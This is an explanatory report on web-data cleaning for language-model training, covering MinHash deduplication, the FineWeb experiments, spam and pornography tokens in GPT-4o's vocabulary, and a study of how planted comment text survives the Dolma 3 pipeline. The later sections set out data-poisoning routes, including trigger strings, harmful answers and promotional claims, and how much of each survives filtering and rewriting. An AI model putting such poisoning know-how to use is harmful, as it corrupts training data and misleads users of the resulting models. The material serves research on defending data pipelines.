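Developers deal with copies mainly through deduplication. Exact matching misses a copy with one changed character, so most pipelines also use MinHash. This method quickly estimates the Jaccard similarity of two documents, which is the share of their combined word sequences that appears in both.

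A page might consist of the twelve words "the council empties brown bins on Monday and green bins on Friday". It has ten three-word sequences, from "the council empties" to "bins on Friday". A scraper copies the page and adds "play free casino slots". The copy has the same ten sequences and four new ones, starting with "on Friday play", so the pages share 10 of 14 sequences, a similarity of 0.71.

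Spinning lowers the similarity more. If the scraper only changes "empties" to "collects", three of the ten sequences change because they contain that word. The two versions then share seven sequences and each has three of its own, so their similarity is 7/13, or 0.54.

Comparing every pair among billions of documents would take far too long, so MinHash reduces each document to a short signature. A hash function assigns each word sequence a fixed arbitrary number, and the program records the smallest number in each document. Across all the sequences in two documents, each is equally likely to have the smallest number, and the program records the same number for both documents only if that sequence occurs in both. The chance that the two numbers match is therefore the Jaccard similarity, which is 10 in 14 for the copy with the casino phrase.

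A match on one hash function is weak evidence that two documents are duplicates, so Penedo and colleagues use 112 hash functions, divided into 14 groups of eight. They count two documents as duplicates if all eight hash values match in at least one group. Two documents with similarity s meet this condition with probability 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴.

| Version of the twelve-word page | Similarity to the original | Chance that FineWeb's settings match it |
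|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 10/10 = 1.00 | 100% |
| "free casino slots" added | 10/13 = 0.77 | 84% |
| "play free casino slots" added | 10/14 = 0.71 | 63% |
| "empties" changed to "collects" | 7/13 = 0.54 | 9% |

FineWeb's settings aim at documents that are at least 75% similar, but the table shows that the boundary is gradual.

Real pages are longer, and FineWeb compares five-word sequences. A 540-word article has 536 of these, and a copy's similarity to it drops below 0.75 once the scraper adds about 180 words at the end. The council page's casino block is far shorter than that, so a match is almost certain. Replacing every tenth word changes half of the five-word sequences, which reduces the similarity to a third and the chance of a match to 0.2%. Spinning is even more effective against longer sequences. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) tested pipelines with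 sequences of 13 tokens, hardly any of which would still match.

Aggregator pages escape near-duplicate detection even when they don't alter the text they copy. If a page consists of ten 100-word excerpts, its similarity to each 540-word source is only about 0.07. *MAP-Neo* (2024), a report on an open Chinese and English model, notes that MinHash works poorly when only part of a text is a duplicate.

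Hashing also misses some reprinted news. *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* (2022) assembled 27,210 historical newswire documents containing 122,876 pairs of duplicates, and trained a neural network to recognise such pairs. In the news and patent portions of C4, the network found many near copies that hashing had missed.

Penedo and colleagues' method helps by putting pages A, B and C in one cluster if A and B both match C, even if A and B don't match each other. A copy with a lot of junk can therefore end up in the original's cluster through another copy with less junk.

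The pipeline in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses MinHash only to find candidate pairs, then checks them by edit distance, the number of token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one document into the other. Replacing every tenth word changes only about 10% of the tokens, so a spun copy should be easy to recognise by edit distance. But the check covers only the pairs MinHash finds, and MinHash may miss heavily spun copies.

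### Removing repeated passages

*DataComp-LM* (2024) points out that some documents combine substantial unique text with passages that occur all over the web, and that finding these passages requires searching within documents. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes such a search, run after MinHash, for exact repeated stretches of at least 50 tokens. The council page's casino block is too short for Dolma 3's search, but this one could find it if the spammer pasted the same words elsewhere.

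On scraped pages, however, the repeated passage is the good text. If the program cuts the article from the scraped copy but not from the original, only the scraper's keywords and links remain in the copy. The RefinedWeb team also tested dropping any document in which repeated passages exceed a set share of the text. This would remove the scraped page, but it could also remove the original.

### Which copy stays

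When a pipeline finds a cluster of near copies, it usually keeps one document, which may not be the original. FineWeb's pipeline chooses the document at random, so if a cluster holds one original and nine scraped copies, the pipeline has a 90% chance of keeping a scraped copy.

The WanJuan-CC pipeline, like Dolma 3's, prefers the newest crawl. It may therefore discard an original that has gone offline and keep a scraped copy from a later crawl. *K2-V2* (2025), a report on a fully open model, describes a rule that prefers curated sources to Common Crawl and then newer documents to older ones. This rule would keep a genuine Wikipedia article over a gambling page that had copied it, if MinHash matched the two.

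Beam's pipeline ranks the copies by source and quality, which is probably the best of these rules for scraped pages. A drop in score from 0.88 to 0.83 is too small for a threshold to detect, but it is enough to rank the copy below the original.

### The FineWeb experiment

The same pages return month after month, so it seems natural to search for duplicates across all crawls at once, as Penedo and colleagues first did. They began with about 36 trillion tokens that had passed a blocklist, a language check and some basic quality rules. Working backwards from the newest crawl, they removed any document that matched one in a crawl they had already processed. This removed up to 90% of the oldest crawls and left 4 trillion tokens.

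Hugging Face, the company behind FineWeb, then trained models with 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from different versions of the dataset and compared their average scores on a fixed set of benchmarks. The model trained on deduplicated text scored little better than the one trained on text with all its duplicates, and far below one trained on RefinedWeb. In an online discussion of the result, the company called the versions with and without duplicates equivalent in performance.

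To find out why, the researchers examined a crawl from late 2013, of which about 31 billion tokens had been kept and 460 billion removed. They deduplicated the removed text separately, which left 171 billion tokens, and trained one model on that and another on the kept text. The model trained on the kept text did worse. The researchers also read samples and saw more advertisements, incoherent lists of keywords and badly formatted text in the kept text than in the removed text.

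Deduplicating each crawl separately worked much better. It left 20 trillion tokens, and a model trained on a sample of them performed as well as one trained on RefinedWeb. Penedo and colleagues suggest that most of the benefit comes from removing clusters with hundreds of thousands of copies, and that removing small clusters can do harm. They also tried milder ways of removing duplicates across crawls, such as keeping one document per web address or one occurrence of each repeated line, but all of them produced worse models than separate deduplication alone.

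The likely reason is that good pages tend to stay online longer than junk. If a useful article appears in 50 crawls and a page of random keywords appears in one, the article has 50 times the weight of the keyword page before deduplication and the same weight afterwards. Repetition across crawls is a weak sign of quality, and deduplicating all the crawls together removes it.

The same arithmetic applies to a hacked page. If 49 crawls captured a page clean and one captured it with spam, deduplicating each crawl separately keeps all 50 copies, and 2% of them contain the spam. If the spam is long enough to prevent a match, deduplicating the crawls together leaves one clean copy and one hacked copy, so half the copies contain the spam. If the spam is short, the hacked copy would match the clean ones, and the spam would remain only if the pipeline kept the hacked copy.

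The experiment is good evidence that deduplication can concentrate junk, but it doesn't measure injected spam. The researchers did not count the advertisements, and some were probably on sites that exist only to host them. They also looked closely at only one crawl, which is more than a decade old and had not yet been through FineWeb's later filters.

Several newer projects deduplicate across crawls but record how many copies each page had. *FineWeb2* (2025), which extends FineWeb to other languages, uses that number to decide how often to repeat the page it kept. This restores some of the weight that long-lived pages lost in deduplication, and it improved models even in languages where deduplication alone had helped little.

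But spammers also make many copies, and developers disagree about how to weight very large clusters of copies. The K2-V2 mix gives a web page a weight of 3 if it had two to five copies and 10 if it had more than 1,000, but the K2-V2 team found that clusters of more than 1,000 usually contain disclaimers and terms and conditions. These pages make up less than 0.01% of the mix. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), which describes a European Portuguese dataset, treats very large clusters as a sign of spam or boilerplate and caps their weight.

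## What a model's vocabulary reveals about its data

Researchers could audit FineWeb and Common Crawl because anyone can download them. OpenAI keeps its training data secret, but it publishes many of its models' vocabularies, since customers pay by the token and want to count tokens in advance. A spam phrase in a vocabulary is evidence that the sample of text the developers used to build the vocabulary contained spam.

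### How byte-pair encoding builds a vocabulary

Most developers build the vocabulary with byte-pair encoding, originally a method for compressing files. It starts with single bytes and merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces in the sample into a new token. It then recounts and repeats until the vocabulary reaches the size the developer wants. In *tiktoken 0.14.0*, the page for OpenAI's tokenizer library, Jain (2026) gives the example of "encoding", which is often split into "encod" and "ing" because "ing" is so common in English.

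Suppose a language is written without spaces, as Chinese is, and each short word below stands for one character. The hyphens only show where the characters meet. A sample of its text contains "bin-day" eight times, "win-big-now" five times, "big-bin" twice and "win-big" once.

| Merge | Most frequent pair | Occurrences | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bin + day | 8 | binday |
| 2 | win + big | 6 | winbig |
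| 3 | winbig + now | 5 | winbignow |

If the developer stops here, the whole advertisement "winbignow" is a single token, while "big-bin" remains two pieces. If the advertisement had occurred only once, the first three merges would have produced "binday", "winbig" and "bigbin" instead. A long phrase becomes one token only after several merges, and only if it was common in the sample.

The program numbers the tokens in the order in which it creates them, so a higher number usually means a rarer token.

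Most tokenizers also split text at spaces first and never merge across a split. "Free casino slots" therefore can't become one token, and its three words look harmless separately. Chinese is written without spaces, so a whole slogan can become one token. This makes spam much easier to see in a Chinese vocabulary than in an English one, even if the two samples contain equal amounts of it.

### The Chinese tokens in GPT-4o

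OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 with a new vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens. GPT-4's had 100,277, according to the marketing blog post *reverse engineering the gpt 5 tokenizer*. The new vocabulary encodes text in languages other than English with fewer tokens.

Tianle Cai, a doctoral student at Princeton University, posted a list of the longest Chinese tokens in GPT-4o's vocabulary on GitHub. AI Incident Database's *GPT-4o's Chinese Tokens Reportedly Compromised by Spam and Pornography* dates the incident to 14 May. Zeyi Yang covered it for MIT Technology Review in *GPT-4o’s Chinese token-training data is polluted by spam and porn websites*. Only three of the 100 longest tokens were phrases that people use in everyday conversation, and the rest were related to gambling or pornography. The longest meant "free Japanese porn video to watch" and had 10.5 characters, presumably because the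 underscore in front counts as half a character.

Users also found that these tokens could make GPT-4o give unrelated answers. OpenAI did not reply to the magazine's questions, according to the copy of the article in the AI Incident Database. The experts quoted in the article thought OpenAI had probably not cleaned the data well enough.

The Hindi and Bengali tokens looked normal. In the text that Fanatical Futurist (2024) reposted, an interviewee named Das suggests that websites in those languages are mostly news sites and attract few spam bots. That may be right, but Hindi and Bengali also put spaces between words, which would split most spam phrases into separate tokens anyway.

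### Labelling the tokens

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Speculating LLMs’ Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, examined the whole Chinese part of the vocabulary instead of the 100 longest tokens. Six researchers with doctorates in fields such as sociology, Chinese linguistics and computer science defined a polluted token as one that encodes undesirable, uncommon or useless content. They and six undergraduates, all native speakers, then sorted the tokens into five polluted categories and a normal one. For long tokens, meaning those with more than two Chinese characters, the results were:

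| Category | Example in translation | Long tokens | Share of long Chinese tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult content | "green grass", which refers to pornographic software | 219 | 13.2% |
| Online gambling | "everyday lottery" | 459 | 27.7% |
| Unofficial online games | "Legend private server" | 14 | 0.8% |
| Online video | "watch online" | 47 | 2.8% |
| Anomalous | "leave something for the master" | 34 | 2.1% |
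| All five | | 773 | 46.6% |

Many of these phrases look innocent. Labellers who were unsure searched Google for the exact phrase in a private browser window, and labelled it as adult or gambling content if at least three of the first five results were. The Chinese name of a Japanese adult film performer met this test, but Donald Trump's Chinese name did not because all the results were news sites. The test shows how websites used a phrase in 2025, a year after GPT-4o's release, but most of the phrases are too specific for the delay to matter much.

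### Why the versions of the paper disagree

According to the published abstract, more than 23% of long Chinese tokens concern pornography or gambling. The paper's table lists 678 such tokens out of about 1,660, or 41%. Including the other three categories brings the share to 46.6%. Zhang and colleagues revised the preprint in October 2026, and the revised abstract gives the figure as more than 40%.

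The 23% probably comes from another set of tokens in the appendix. The researchers trained their detector on 3,920 labelled tokens, of which 912 (23.3%) were polluted. But this set includes two-character tokens, and the 912 include games, videos and anomalous phrases, so the figure doesn't match the abstract's description of either the tokens or the pollution. The published paper also puts the number of long Chinese tokens in the vocabulary at over 3,500, which the preprint corrects to over 1,600. The larger number probably includes two-character tokens too. A screenshot of the labelling page shows 2,618 two-character tokens and 923 longer ones, or 3,541 in total, although 923 doesn't match the later count of 1,660.

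The best estimate is that 41% of the long tokens relate to pornography or gambling. If the 3,920 labelled tokens include all the long ones, about 2,260 have two characters, and only 139 of those (6%) are polluted.

The gap between 6% and 46.6% is unsurprising because most everyday Chinese words have one or two characters, and longer sequences seldom recur exactly unless they are names, set phrases or advertising. Cai's list of the 100 longest tokens came from the most polluted part of the vocabulary. The 912 polluted tokens are less than half a percent of the vocabulary's 200,000.

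### Nine vocabularies compared

Some vocabularies contain too many Chinese tokens to label by hand. GLM-4, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, has about 28,000. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a version of GLM-4 to assign each token a category, based on the category definitions and the titles and snippets of the token's top ten Google results. This detector labelled every vocabulary below except GPT-4o's, which people had labelled. The second column is calculated from the paper's counts and percentages.

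| Vocabulary | Long Chinese tokens, roughly | Adult or gambling | All polluted | Share polluted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.5, o1, o3, o4-mini | 1,660 | 678 | 773 | 46.6% |
| Llama 3 | 104 | 2 | 6 | 5.77% |
| MiniCPM | 104 | 2 | 6 | 5.77% |
| BLOOM | 7,000 | 8 | 118 | 1.68% |
| Qwen2 to Qwen3 | 4,800 | 14 | 48 | 1.00% |
| GLM-4 | 7,600 | 6 | 19 | 0.25% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 10,000 | 6 | 17 | 0.17% |
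| Gemma 1 and 2 | 1,250 | 0 | 1 | 0.08% |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | not given | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The rows for Llama 3 and MiniCPM are identical. The two models may share a vocabulary, or one row may be a copying error.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that polluted tokens are widespread, but their lists suggest that GPT-4o is unusually polluted. The 17 polluted tokens from DeepSeek include "sex life", "sexual disease", "play game" and the first four characters of Aristotle's name. GLM-4's include the popular game League of Legends and several recipe phrases, such as one about heating vegetable oil in a wok. These are ordinary Chinese phrases or fragments of them. Apart from GPT-4o's, only Qwen's list has more than a couple of gambling phrases, and more than half of its 48 tokens concern games.

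### From token numbers to amounts of text

Zhang and colleagues also tried to estimate how much polluted text had produced the tokens. They started from Zipf's law, the observation that a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the most common word occurs about twice as often as the second and ten times as often as the tenth. Since byte-pair encoding creates frequent tokens first, a token's number can serve as its rank.

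They built vocabularies from open datasets, counted how often each token occurred, and fitted the curve

F(i) = exp(a) × i^b

where i is the token's number, F(i) is its frequency, and a and b are constants estimated from the data. Taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line, ln F = a + b ln i. If b were −1, token 100,000 would be half as frequent as token 50,000.

Real tokens scatter widely around any such line, so Zhang and colleagues fitted three lines by quantile regression, which can set different penalties for points above and below a line. Equal penalties give a middle line with half of the tokens on each side. If the penalty for a point above the line is 999 times the penalty for one equally far below, the line rises until only about 0.1% of the tokens lie above it. That line is the upper limit, and a similar calculation gives a lower limit.

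Byte-pair encoding also limits a token's frequency. A token can't occur more often than any of its parts or less often than a longer token that contains it. In the example with the bins, "winbig" must occur at least as often as "winbignow" and no more often than "win".

The researchers then tested whether lines fitted to one dataset work on another. They mixed Chinese pages from Common Crawl into four open datasets, so they knew the true frequencies. In most combinations, more than 96% of the frequencies fell between the limits. When they applied lines from the other datasets to Dolma, only 60% to 69% fell between them. The limits are far apart by design, so even the high scores show only that the datasets have a similar spread.

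To estimate the polluted share of Chinese text, they multiplied each token's estimated frequency by its size in bytes, then divided the total for polluted tokens by the total for all Chinese tokens. They checked this method on mC4, a multilingual counterpart of C4. It estimated that 3.13% of the Chinese text was polluted, compared with the 2.14% they found in the dataset itself. The estimate is about 46% too high, which is reasonable for a method that uses only the vocabulary. The method was less reliable for individual categories.

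The 2.14% measures polluted phrases, not polluted pages. The ordinary words on a gambling page don't count towards it, while phrases such as "watch online" count even on a legitimate video site.

### The estimate for GPT-4o

For GPT-4o, Zhang and colleagues used the performer's name, which has five characters and is token number 185,946. The vocabulary also has separate tokens for characters 2–3, 2–4, and 2–5 of the name, which byte-pair encoding created as it built the full name. The researchers judged that all of these tokens occur only in connection with this performer.

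The middle line gives an estimate of 0.000085% for the name's share of the text. A name is only a small part of any page that mentions it, so the researchers measured its share of the text on such pages in Common Crawl. They divided 0.000085% by that share and estimated that 0.5% of the Chinese training data consisted of pages related to the performer. This implies that the name made up only about one part in 5,900 of those pages. Many of them were probably long lists of video titles rather than pages about one person.

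As a check, they added pages containing the name to the Pile, an open and mostly English dataset, until those pages made up 0.5% of the mixture, and then built a new vocabulary from it. The name became token 181,497, close to its number in GPT-4o's vocabulary, and the three shorter tokens were also close to their GPT-4o numbers. Larger and smaller proportions gave clearly different numbers.

The method draws its lines from the Pile and similar datasets, so a good result in this check on the Pile doesn't show that the method works on OpenAI's data, which may be very different. The percentages also refer to different totals. The formula gives a share of the Chinese text, but in the Pile experiment the pages were 0.5% of all the text. If Chinese made up a tenth of OpenAI's sample, 0.5% of the Chinese text would be 0.05% of the whole. Zhang and colleagues call the estimate speculation and say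 they can't verify it without OpenAI's data.

They also write that the name appears about 2.6 times as often as the polite Chinese word for "hello", token 188,633. The two token numbers are too close together for the fitted line to produce such a gap. With b at −1, the name would be only 1.4% more frequent. But the formula they cite for this comparison also multiplies by size, and the name has five characters while the greeting has two, which alone gives a ratio of 2.5. The name therefore probably takes up about 2.6 times as much text as the greeting but occurs about equally often.

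### A page with spam at both ends

A token doesn't show what kind of page it came from, so Zhang and colleagues also chose a page in mC4 and looked for GPT-4o's polluted tokens on it. The page was captured from a Chinese news website in October 2019. The middle was normal text, but the beginning and end were full of gambling phrases. One phrase, the name of a lottery game, appeared 67 times.

This mixed page follows the same pattern as the hypothetical council page, with much more spam, but it is real and passed through a pipeline into a widely used dataset. It's less clear that the spam was injected. The address is no longer online, and its folder names are Chinese for "inspirational" and "book responses", so the page may have been a scraped essay on a junk site. Zhang and colleagues describe only this page and don't estimate how common such pages are.

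The page also shows how spam can have an outsized effect on a vocabulary. Byte-pair encoding counts occurrences, not pages, so 1,500 pages like this one would contribute 100,000 occurrences of the phrase. An ordinary expression that appears once per page would need 100,000 pages to reach the same count.

### Why GPT-4o fails on its own tokens

Zhang and colleagues asked ten OpenAI models to explain polluted and normal Chinese tokens, and separately to repeat them. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, judged the explanations, while a repetition had to match exactly. These are five of the ten:

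| Model | Explained, normal | Explained, polluted | Repeated, normal | Repeated, polluted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (older vocabulary) | 86.1% | 72.2% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 88.0% | 43.7% | 96.0% | 54.2% |
| GPT-4.5 preview | 81.8% | 47.9% | 97.1% | 60.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.2% | 46.2% | 96.7% | 51.7% |
| o4-mini | 91.4% | 39.7% | 92.6% | 36.8% |

GPT-4 Turbo is a useful comparison because its vocabulary has no polluted tokens, so it processes the same phrases as sequences of smaller, common pieces. It also did 14 percentage points worse at explaining the polluted phrases than the normal ones, so some of them are obscure, but GPT-4o's gap was 44 points. Repeating a phrase is a cleaner test because it requires no knowledge of Chinese gambling, and GPT-4 Turbo made no mistakes at it.

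The usual explanation is that these tokens appeared too rarely in the newer models' training text. A model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. Embeddings start out random and become meaningful only as their tokens appear in training. If developers build the vocabulary from text that contains spam and then remove the spam before training, the gambling tokens stay in the vocabulary but rarely or never appear in the training text. Researchers call these tokens under-trained, and their embeddings remain close to random. When a user types the gambling phrase, the model receives one nearly meaningless token instead of several familiar characters.

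Zhang and colleagues prefer a slightly different explanation, that the spam was present in pretraining but absent from the later stages, in which the model learns to follow instructions. They observed that a model given one polluted token tends to answer with others. Pages like the one in mC4, where gambling phrases follow one another, could teach that association, whereas a token that never appeared in training should have no associations. They support the observation with examples but don't say how often the model responds this way.

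In tests, GPT-4o repeated more than half of the polluted tokens correctly and explained 44% of them, which would be very unlikely if none had occurred in its training data. Some successes may come from phrases that also have legitimate uses, such as "watch online". OpenAI's filters may also have removed most of the spam but not all of it.

### Why the vocabulary is weak evidence about training data

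The polluted tokens are strong evidence about the text OpenAI used to build the vocabulary. Byte-pair encoding creates tokens by merging frequent sequences, so it could not have produced a ten-character pornographic slogan unless that slogan was common in the sample. The tokens are much weaker evidence about the text OpenAI used to train the model.

The text used to build a vocabulary can differ a lot from the pretraining data in size and in cleaning. DeepSeek built its vocabulary from 24 gigabytes of text, according to Zhang and colleagues. That is about 6 billion tokens at Jain's average of four bytes per token, while pretraining datasets contain trillions. A developer may also take the vocabulary sample early, before the filters and deduplication are ready. A spam template with a million copies would then count a million times towards the vocabulary, even if deduplication later reduced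 it to one copy in the training data.

GPT-4o handles its polluted tokens poorly, which further weakens the inference. If OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on as much spam as the vocabulary suggests, the model should handle these phrases well. Its failures suggest that the training data was cleaner than the sample. The 0.5% estimate therefore applies, at best, to the sample.

Some developers also reuse tokens from other developers' vocabularies. Llama 3's vocabulary combines about 100,000 tokens from OpenAI's tokenizer library with 28,000 that Meta added. Qwen and GLM-4 also built on OpenAI's older vocabulary. The token lists of all three models therefore partly reflect text that OpenAI collected.

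A clean vocabulary doesn't prove that the training data was clean. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the absence of polluted tokens in GPT-4's vocabulary may indicate clean data. But if Llama 3's vocabulary includes all of GPT-4's and has only 104 long Chinese tokens, GPT-4's can't have more than 104. With so little room for Chinese phrases of any kind, a lot of gambling spam could have left no trace. Developers can also delete embarrassing tokens by hand before they release a model.

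A vocabulary also does not show who put the spam on a page. The same gambling token could come from hacked ministry sites, hijacked subdomains or casinos' own websites.

### OpenAI's newer models

OpenAI kept using GPT-4o's vocabulary after the problem became public. Zhang and colleagues note in the published version of their paper that GPT-5 and gpt-oss, a family of OpenAI models with downloadable weights, have the same polluted tokens. *tiktoken 3.2.0* (2026), the changelog of an independent tokenizer library, describes the gpt-oss vocabulary as identical to GPT-4o's except for its special tokens, which mark things such as the start of a message.

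It's less clear which vocabulary OpenAI's 2026 models use. The release notes for the company's public library, as quoted on GitHub (2026), list no new vocabulary for the May 2026 version. The August version still uses GPT-4o's vocabulary in its example code, and its page doesn't mention GPT-6. OpenAI may have kept the old vocabulary for GPT-6, or replaced it without adding the new one to the library.

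The fault may not persist even if the vocabulary does, because OpenAI could train a model to handle the neglected tokens, for instance with exercises in repeating them. Zhang and colleagues tested no models later than 2025, even in the October 2026 version of their paper. Anyone with access to a newer model could run the repetition test in an afternoon. Researchers can also examine the embeddings of gpt-oss directly for signs that the gambling tokens received little training.

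## Following inserted text through a data pipeline

A polluted token shows that spam was in a dataset, but not how much the cleaning steps had already removed. Graf and colleagues measured this directly by putting known text into the comment sections of Common Crawl pages, running the pages through the steps used for Dolma 3, and counting how often the text remained at the end.

### The simulation

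The method, called HalfLife, estimates the chance that text meant for a randomly chosen web page reaches the training data:

P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered)

P(injectable) is the chance that outsiders can add text to the page. P(captured) is the chance that added text is still there after crawling and text extraction. P(not filtered) is the chance that the page then passes the filters. Each probability after the first is conditional on getting through the previous stage, so multiplying the three gives the overall chance.

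To estimate the first term, the researchers took 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 crawl and searched their code for signs of comment software. They found comments on 3.4% of the pages, or about 6,200. Posting test comments on live sites could have harmed the owners, so the researchers replaced the existing comments in the stored copies. The test text was questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words. Resiliparse, the extraction tool used for Dolma 3, kept 71.9% of the inserted comments.

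The pages then went through Dolma 3's heuristic filters, its English filter and its quality classifier. For a million crawled pages, the results work out as follows:

| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| The inserted text survives extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| The page passes the heuristic filters | 28.8% | 7,040 |
| The page passes the English filter | 40.4% | 2,840 |
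| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 1,340 |

The three filter rates multiply to 5.5%, and all five stage rates multiply to 0.13%. The paper's introduction gives 0.15%, but the stage rates support the lower figure.

Much of the loss is unrelated to the inserted text. The English filter removes three pages in five, presumably because most of those pages are in other languages. If the heuristic filters treat English pages like any others, an English page with comments has about a 10% chance of carrying the inserted text through the whole pipeline (0.719 × 0.288 × 0.471). The rates look realistic for Dolma 3. In the simulation, 11.6% of pages passed both the heuristic and the English filters, and Ettinger and colleagues report about 15% for the real collection.

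For comparison, Graf and colleagues ran the pages with their original comments, and 7.2% passed the filters. They conclude that the test text had no significant effect on extraction or quality filtering. The pass rate with test text is still about a quarter lower, so the insertions may have caused some pages to fail, but the kind of page clearly matters more than the comment.

The 3.4% probably overestimates how many pages a stranger could post on, because it counts pages with comments, and many sites accept comments only from people with an account. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comment software, 84,429 (23%) had a form that worked without an account. If the same share applies to the simulation, the overall chance for an anonymous commenter falls from 0.13% to 0.03%. Some of those sites also have spam protection on the server, which a scan of the HTML can't detect.

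The simulation also provides little evidence about deduplication. Graf and colleagues included a step that removes duplicate documents, and it did not affect survival, but their pages came from a single crawl, whereas Dolma 3 combines many. In the real pipeline, deduplication would remove many captures of a page with an inserted comment, though at least one copy would usually remain.

### The comparison with Wikipedia

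Earlier research on planted text focused on Wikipedia, which anyone can edit. Graf and colleagues point out that Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3's pool, about half their own figure of 0.13%.

The 0.13% is a share of crawled pages before any filtering, while Wikipedia's 0.067% is a share of the documents left after most of the filtering. Per million crawled pages, about 2,840 contain the inserted text and pass the heuristic and English filters. In Dolma 3, roughly 154,000 pages per million pass those filters, so the inserted text would be in about 1.8% of the pool's documents, or 27 times Wikipedia's share.

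Counting documents exaggerates the difference, however, because an inserted comment is about 50 tokens long and the average Wikipedia document in the pool has about 550. The comments would contain about two and a half times as many tokens as Wikipedia, or a little over half as many as Wikipedia if the attacker could use only the 23% of pages that have anonymous forms.

All these figures are upper bounds for this route because they assume that somebody comments on every available page on the web. They don't measure how much planted text is in Dolma 3 now.

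### Why advertisements drop out

Automated advertising also puts third-party text on reputable pages, but only after a browser runs a script in the page. An advertising network then auctions an empty slot, and the winner's advertisement fills it. Common Crawl doesn't run scripts, so it stores the slot empty.

Graf and colleagues examined 1.06 million of these slots on 330,567 stored pages. About 93% were empty placeholders and 0.15% were image banners. They found no text advertisements and couldn't classify the rest.

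Running the scripts hardly changes this. The researchers reloaded 10,000 of the pages in an automated browser, and most slots filled. But 76% of the slots held a frame from another website, and browsers keep its contents separate from the text of the page. Another 5.6% had text in the page itself, none of it from advertisers. Two thirds of these slots held topic suggestions that Google shows when no advertisement fills the slot, and the rest held stray program code.

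The study left out sponsored articles, affiliate links and other advertising that publishers place themselves. A publisher's own server usually sends that text as part of the page, so it can reach the archive just as a comment can. The same should be true of rented sections and of casino links that an intruder has saved in an article.

### What rewriting removes and keeps

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. To see what this does to inserted text, Graf and colleagues took pages that had passed all the filters, split them into paragraphs of up to 225 words, and asked GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase each one in the style of Wikipedia. They tested four kinds of inserted text, three of which used a trigger, a short string meant to set off unwanted behaviour in the trained model.

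| Planted text | Documents | What the researchers looked for | Share that kept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters after a trigger | 257 | The trigger and the random characters | 1.2% |
| A question repeated word for word after a trigger | 310 | The exact repetition | 1.0% |
| A harmful answer with a trigger | 300 | The trigger | 6.7% |
| The same harmful answer | 300 | The content of the answer | 70.0% |
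| A claim that one company is better than another | 300 | The claim | 65.3% |

Rewriting is therefore good at removing strange strings but not ordinary statements, which makes sense because the instruction was to keep the meaning and change the wording. Rewriting may also make a planted claim harder to find later. The claims began as a question and an answer, but that format survived in only 34.3% of documents. In the other documents that kept the claim, it had become ordinary prose like the text around it.

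Casino spam falls between these cases. It contains readable phrases, but much of it is a list of brand names. A paraphrasing model might drop the list as noise or write a neat sentence about online slots. The study didn't test this, and its results come from one model with one prompt.

### Menus, footers and hidden text

Comments usually come below an article, close to the main text. Spam on hacked sites is often in a header, a footer, a list of links or an element that visitors can't see. Extraction tools treat these places differently. Many of the large open datasets take their text from the three sources below.

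| | Common Crawl's text files | Resiliparse | Trafilatura |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menus and footers | Kept | Mostly removed | Mostly removed, more strictly |
| Comments | Kept | Optional | Kept unless switched off |
| Average length of a page, in characters | 6,580 | 3,227 | 2,901 |
| Unwanted snippets kept in a 2026 test | Not tested | 22.8% | 6.6% |
| Examples of datasets | C4, the first Dolma | DataComp-LM's, Dolma 3 | RefinedWeb, FineWeb |

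Common Crawl publishes plain text (WET files) alongside the HTML. On its mailing list, Smatanik (2016), in *WARC to WET transformation (HTML to plain text)*, asked how the conversion works. Nagel, the Common Crawl engineer, replied that it was not perfect and that better tools existed. In 2020 Tom Morris, another list member, explained that the program strips out the HTML tags but has no step for removing boilerplate, the menus and notices that recur across a site.

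A spam block in a footer should therefore pass into these files. The average lengths in the table come from *DataComp-LM*, which compared the tools on about 900,000 pages. The other two tools leave out more than half of the text in the WET files. C4 used WET files, and if its multilingual counterpart mC4 did too, that would help explain how the page with gambling phrases at both ends kept them.

Penedo and colleagues rejected the WET files for FineWeb because the files contained too many menus. They also trained one model on WET text and another on Trafilatura's output, with very little other filtering, and the Trafilatura model did clearly better.

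Resiliparse has two modes. In the example in Resiliparse's *HTML2Text*, the plain mode returns the menu and copyright line along with the article. The main-content mode removes navigation, sidebars, footers and some advertisements. It also removes invisible elements, but only those it can recognise without rendering the page (working out how it would look on a screen).

That exception matters for hacked sites because intruders had used style settings to hide the spam on most of the hacked Indonesian pages. A browser applies every style rule before it draws a page, but Resiliparse processes only the code, so it will detect some hidden blocks and miss others. No published test appears to show how many it misses.

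Trafilatura works in stages (Barbaresi, 2021). It first removes parts of the page whose labels mark them as unwanted, such as a block called "nav". It then looks for labels that usually mark the main text, and checks the type, length and link density (the share of words inside links) of each piece it finds. If the result looks faulty, it runs two other extraction programs on the page and compares the outputs, generally preferring a much longer one. As a last resort, it collects any text the earlier stages may have missed.

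Link density should work well against lists of links. Suppose the casino block on the council page has 60 words, 45 of them linked. Its link density is 75%, while the bin rules, with two linked words in 540, have a density below 1%. The link lists that BADIIS sends to search crawlers would stand out in the same way. The fallbacks could undo some of this filtering, because a preference for longer output can bring back text that the first stage dropped.

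The strictness also depends on the settings. According to Trafilatura's *Python usage*, a precision mode discards sections with many links, prunes comments more heavily and skips the fallbacks. A recall mode relaxes the limits on links to lose less of the article.

### How much the choice of tool matters

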